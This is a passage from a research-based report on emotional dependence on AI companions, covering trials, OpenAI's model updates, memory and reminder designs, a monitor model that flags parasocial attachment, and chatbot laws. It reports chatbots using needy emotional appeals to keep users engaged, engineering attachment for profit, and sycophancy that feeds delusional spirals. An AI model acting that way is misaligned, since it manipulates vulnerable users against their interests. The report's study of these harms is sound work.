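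Intervention can also take away something valuable. Bye and Kuhlmann report that when China prohibited companies from engineering emotional dependence in 2026, major platforms removed their companion features, cutting millions of users off from their accumulated interactions. They also estimate that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o that year affected 800,000 people, whose protests many commentators treated as proof of dangerous dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann contrast this with medicine, where doctors screen individuals instead of presuming that everyone is compromised, because most patients who take even a potent drug don't become dependent on it.

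This is a good argument against judging all attached users alike, but it doesn't show that their attachment is safe. People can know what they are using and still be harmed by it, as smokers are. The evidence is also mixed on whether talking to an AI is better than silence. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford in which people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. For these users, the alternative might really be silence. The blog attributes their low well-being to the confiding, but unhappy people with nobody else to tell also have more reason to confide in a chatbot.

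*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported feeling lonelier when asked a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions could improve users' mental health while harming their relationships with other people. The month-long trials found little lasting benefit, but they didn't focus on people who had nobody else to talk to.

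### The company's side of the relationship

The comparison with glasses leaves out the company. An optician can't change the lenses overnight, watch what the wearer reads or earn more each time they put the glasses on. A chatbot company can alter the product, monitor conversations and profit from keeping people engaged. Besides acting needy, some chatbots unlock new abilities when people use them more often, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*

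*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games to work out who is responsible when users come to harm. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, observers reported a rise in suicides among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Goethe couldn't rewrite copies already sold or see how each reader was reacting. Game developers can update a game after release. A chatbot company has less control over the story than a game developer does, because each user helps write it, but it still chooses the chatbot's initial personality, restricts some topics and can see how people use the product. The paper concludes that the company is morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though it can't control every reply.

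Bye and Kuhlmann agree that companies can engineer attachment for profit, and that children and people in crisis face real risks. They complain, in part, that OpenAI drew people into continuous engagement with GPT-4o and then withdrew it, and that others then dismissed users' distress as delusion. But they disagree with the assumption that the user is the one who needs correcting.

Dependence on a profitable company isn't always a reason to avoid its product. People with diabetes rely on a few insulin manufacturers, and governments can regulate prices and protect supplies without asking patients to use less insulin. However, patients can often switch to another brand of insulin, while replacing an AI companion may be harder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, points out that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion.

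A company's control therefore makes dependence riskier, but not always harmful. If the company never exploits a user's attachment and keeps the service running, she may lose nothing, though she still has to trust the company to keep behaving this way.

### A housebound user

Suppose a retired teacher with severe lung disease can't leave her flat and talks to a companion app for two hours a day. We can't tell much from the amount of time alone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing someone's emotions. The table applies each account to her.

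| Account | Her dependence is benign if | It is harmful if |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction criteria | She can stop when she needs to sleep or has a visitor | She keeps failing to cut down while her health or relationships suffer |
| *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* | She is upset when the app changes but adjusts | Changes repeatedly cause lasting distress or disrupt her daily life |
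| Bye and Kuhlmann | She understands what the app is and it gives her something she would otherwise lack | The company manufactures an appearance of care to exploit her |
| Company control | The company warns her of changes and supports her other relationships | It uses her attachment to keep her paying, or abruptly withdraws the app |

These accounts can give different answers. Suppose she sleeps well, enjoys her niece's visits on Sundays and calls the app the best part of her day. On reflection, she endorses her reliance on it, which meets the test in Claude's constitution. She shows no sign of addiction, and Bye and Kuhlmann would object if a nurse recorded her two hours a day as a symptom. But if the company closes the app next month, she could still be badly hurt, even if she has used it sensibly.

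Now suppose the app stays open, but she starts ignoring her niece's calls to keep talking to it. She may still say she is happy with the arrangement, and she may still spend only two hours a day on it. But the argument that her only alternative is silence no longer applies, because her niece is trying to talk to her.

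## What reduces dependence and capture?

In trials with people, users were less sad to lose a chatbot that was less affectionate, and a tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not lower students' later test scores. Few other measures against dependence have this kind of evidence. Companies have mostly tested whether chatbots give better replies, which doesn't show whether users cope better without the chatbots. The evidence on capture is weaker still, because researchers have no established way to measure it.

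### Why measures against wrong answers aren't enough

A chatbot can show how uncertain it is, link to its sources or prompt users to check important claims. All three target overreliance by helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a programmer catches 12 of the 20 errors in an AI's code, and warnings about uncertain passages raise this to 18. Her rate of overreliance falls from 40% to 10%, but she is no better able to finish a day's work during an outage. Better warnings might deepen her dependence by giving her a good reason to use the AI for more of her work. They also wouldn't help a man who depends on a companion app emotionally and can't sleep when it is down.

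Prompts to verify an AI's answers come closer to addressing capture, because a captured person has stopped checking the AI against anything else. But they work only if the person looks outside the conversation. If a prompt linked to an article, the woman who has a chatbot judge her sister's objections could have it judge the article too. In simulations by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, delusional spirals still occurred when the chatbot said only true things and the user knew it might be sycophantic.

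### Changing how the model replies

The best-tested way to reduce functional dependence is to withhold the finished answer, as the hint-giving tutor did in Bastani's experiment. This suits people who want to learn, but a programmer with a deadline will probably switch to a chatbot that writes the code.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most direct test of ways to reduce emotional dependence. The relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot caused less separation distress than the relationship-seeking ones. They also reduced reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, by 2.7 points out of 100. Participants found them less likeable but almost exactly as helpful, so a company could probably switch to a relationship-avoiding version without making its chatbot seem less useful. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's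 manner did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics.

Making AI colder may carry its own risks. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that coldness can hurt people whose distress comes partly from not being believed. They also expect users who can't have emotional conversations on regulated platforms to move to open models and role-play communities, where nobody can see the harm. Their argument is philosophical, and they didn't test it. Kirk's trial found no sign that colder versions harmed people's emotional health, but its participants were a cross-section of UK adults, not people in crisis.

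OpenAI has tried to keep ChatGPT friendly while training it to point users towards other people. In an example the company published, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to an AI feel easier. OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance after its October 2025 update to GPT-5.

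| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in live traffic | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer fell short of OpenAI's standards |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% met the standards, up from 50% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the automated scores more precisely, as 0.507 and 0.976, so failures fell by about 95%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, but they compared the update with a different model. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated. None of the three tests measured users' dependence, and someone could regularly receive excellent replies about the value of friends without ever contacting one.

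Later models still score near the top of OpenAI's tests, but their scores haven't risen steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from long conversations with simulated users, designed to provoke bad replies. On emotional reliance, 98.9% of the previous default model's replies met the standards, compared with 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI calls the two models largely comparable on this test and saw no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments.

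Small differences in the failure rate per reply can matter in a long conversation. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 20% chance of at least one failure at the older model's rate and a 55% chance at the newer one's. But failures probably cluster, because models tend to keep a stance once they have taken it. Fewer conversations would then go wrong, but those that did would contain several bad replies.

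OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the aim to users of all ages, saying the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with them. For users under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In OpenAI's tests for this age group, GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance.

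The October 2025 update also trained GPT-5 not to affirm delusional claims. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians counted 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, and the automated score rose from 27% to 92%. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the conversations in such tests are typically very long and include bad replies from older models. The tests therefore partly measure whether a chatbot can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, as Mehta and colleagues asked for, but they don't measure whether the user recovers.

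Pointing people elsewhere might also weaken capture. If the chatbot told the woman with the moral questions to ring her sister before deciding, she would probably do it, because she does what the chatbot recommends. Whether this helped would depend on whether she let her sister change her mind or went back to the chatbot to make the final decision.

Having the AI accept a goodbye is a simpler change, and De Freitas and colleagues tested it on people. Participants who received a neutral farewell left sooner than those who received an emotional appeal. A company could adopt the neutral farewell at once. The experiment covered a single session, so it showed only that the change saves users a minute or so.

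### Breaks, reminders and memory

ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI announced this alongside the October 2025 results but gave no figures on whether people take the breaks or become less dependent. A reminder based on session length also misses regular use in shorter sessions. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night spends 14 hours a week with it but would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use.

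Other reminders tell users that the chatbot isn't human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes their concern that such messages could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. They also doubt that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, which is plausible, since many users in relationships with AI already know what they are talking to. Their paper argues that reminders could backfire but doesn't measure whether they do. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

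Shi and colleagues propose a different kind of notice, which would tell users when a conversation has shifted from a task to emotional support, because dependence can begin in ordinary task use. They also want chatbots to regularly encourage users to share the same concerns with a friend, relative or professional. They would limit what a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, because they argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. They haven't tested these proposals.

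Two trials cast doubt on the case for limiting memory. In Kirk's trial, giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, which they asked for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third had the person's answers to a questionnaire.

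People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whichever version they used. Closeness averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without any personal information. At the end, participants judged unusual uses the AI suggested for a household object, including some that were impossible. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

Some smaller differences suggested that memory had an effect. The amount of personal information people shared rose faster when the chatbot had memory, and they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. But these results were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. People in the memory group were also less likely than those without personalisation to say afterwards that seeking care from a chatbot was acceptable.

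More worryingly, Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days, people had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Removing memory would not have prevented this, since the drop occurred both with memory and without any personal information. People whose chatbot had used the questionnaire showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that drawing on survey answers makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a human adviser.

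Neither trial lasted long enough for a chatbot to build up years of shared history with a user, and neither tested whether the prospect of losing that history makes people reluctant to leave. Limiting memory might therefore do more to make leaving easier than to reduce attachment. Imposing a limit on existing users could also hurt them, because they might feel they had lost their companion if it suddenly forgot their past.

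### Moving a companion or losing it

Letting users export their data would make it easier to change services, although they couldn't take the companion's underlying model with them. Export would help most with functional dependence, where a user needs their notes and projects more than a particular voice. No known trial has tested whether export makes people less dependent.

Studies also haven't directly tested whether it helps to warn users before a company withdraws a model. The Replika and GPT-4o episodes suggest that sudden changes cause distress, but they can't show how much a warning would have helped, because neither company gave notice to some users and withheld it from others. Notice could also prolong distress for someone who spends a month dreading the date, but it gives people time to find other support, save their conversations or say goodbye.

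*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes designing companions so that an ending does less damage. Role-play is a particular concern because users may become attached to fictional characters and be distressed when they lose them. In the proposed design, a user nervous about approaching a new friend at lunch practises with a character that the app clearly separates from the main companion. The companion then returns to discuss how to use the practice in real life. The paper reports no measurements of the design's effects.

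### A second model that watches the conversation

A company can have another AI model check a conversation for signs of harmful attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this on 30 invented dialogues. In ten, a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment to a character) was developing. Another ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no such relationship, and the last ten had neither. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the conversation so far and judged five times whether the relationship was parasocial. The table shows how many dialogues the system would have blocked under each of three blocking rules.

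| Positive judgements needed | Parasocial (of 10) | Sycophantic only (of 10) | Neither (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

When all five judgements had to agree, the screen got a perfect score, usually within the first few exchanges. In one dialogue, the user's opening message was enough because it included the line "You're the only source I trust now". That line suggests epistemic capture more than affection, so a similar screen might work for capture too.

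A perfect score on 30 dialogues is weak evidence. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and zero false alarms in 20 dialogues are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 14%. Claude also wrote the dialogues, which may have made the signs unusually easy for another Claude model to recognise. If 0.15% of real conversations showed harmful attachment and the screen wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 13% of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every real case. Checking each message five times used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

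The experiment didn't test what should happen after the system raises a flag. It could rephrase the reply or stop the conversation, but stopping might feel like rejection to the people the system is meant to protect. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a similar supervisor called SHIELD, which checks a companion's replies for emotional overattachment, manipulative attempts to keep the user engaged, and harmful role-play. They recommend keeping such controls separate from the companion model, partly because training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic and less reliable.

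A screen that checks one conversation at a time will also miss someone who asks a single deferential question every day. OpenAI has built summaries that carry safety information between conversations, though they cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without these summaries. Similar summaries may therefore be able to track dependence without making replies worse, but this would mean keeping a record of users' emotional lives.

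A person can watch for problems too. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to designate a trusted contact. If a user later stops listening to friends, a contact chosen while things were going well could keep them connected to someone other than the AI. This benefit is also untested.

### What the law requires

In 2025, New York passed the first US law specifically on chatbots. The law, which took effect that November, requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, the California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. For users known to be minors,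 they must also avoid sexually explicit material, disclose that they aren't human and suggest a break every three hours.

Neither law clearly covers every general-purpose assistant. New York's applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Shi and colleagues call the definition in California's SB 243 reasonably broad, but want it to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously. They also object that the California law regulates isolated interactions. A user who gradually stopped confiding in friends over six months could receive every required notice without anyone detecting the change.

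China regulates dependence more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, a description that could include some general-purpose assistants. The draft required providers to assess users' dependence, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Repeated assessments could in principle detect changes in dependence over months. The prohibition on engineering emotional dependence, which Bye and Kuhlmann criticise, followed in 2026.

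In the United States, legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, by JCOTS's count. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243, and most proposals combine regular disclosures, crisis protocols and stricter rules for minors. Many exempt customer service bots, workplace tools, smart speakers and video game characters, and JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots. Some require annual safety reports, but a company's yearly totals don't show whether individual users are becoming more dependent. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August, although the House had approved a bill requiring disclosures and, for minors, break reminders.

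Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommends that the state's rules cover all chatbots, not only those labeled "companions", because it finds that the risks come from the technology and its design. Its options include break reminders every two hours, a ban on making chatbots harder to leave than to keep using, and default models with limited sycophancy and no romantic conversation. Adults could create an account to turn the romantic features on. JCOTS acknowledges that such policies are untested and suggests reviewing the data companies would have to report after the first year.
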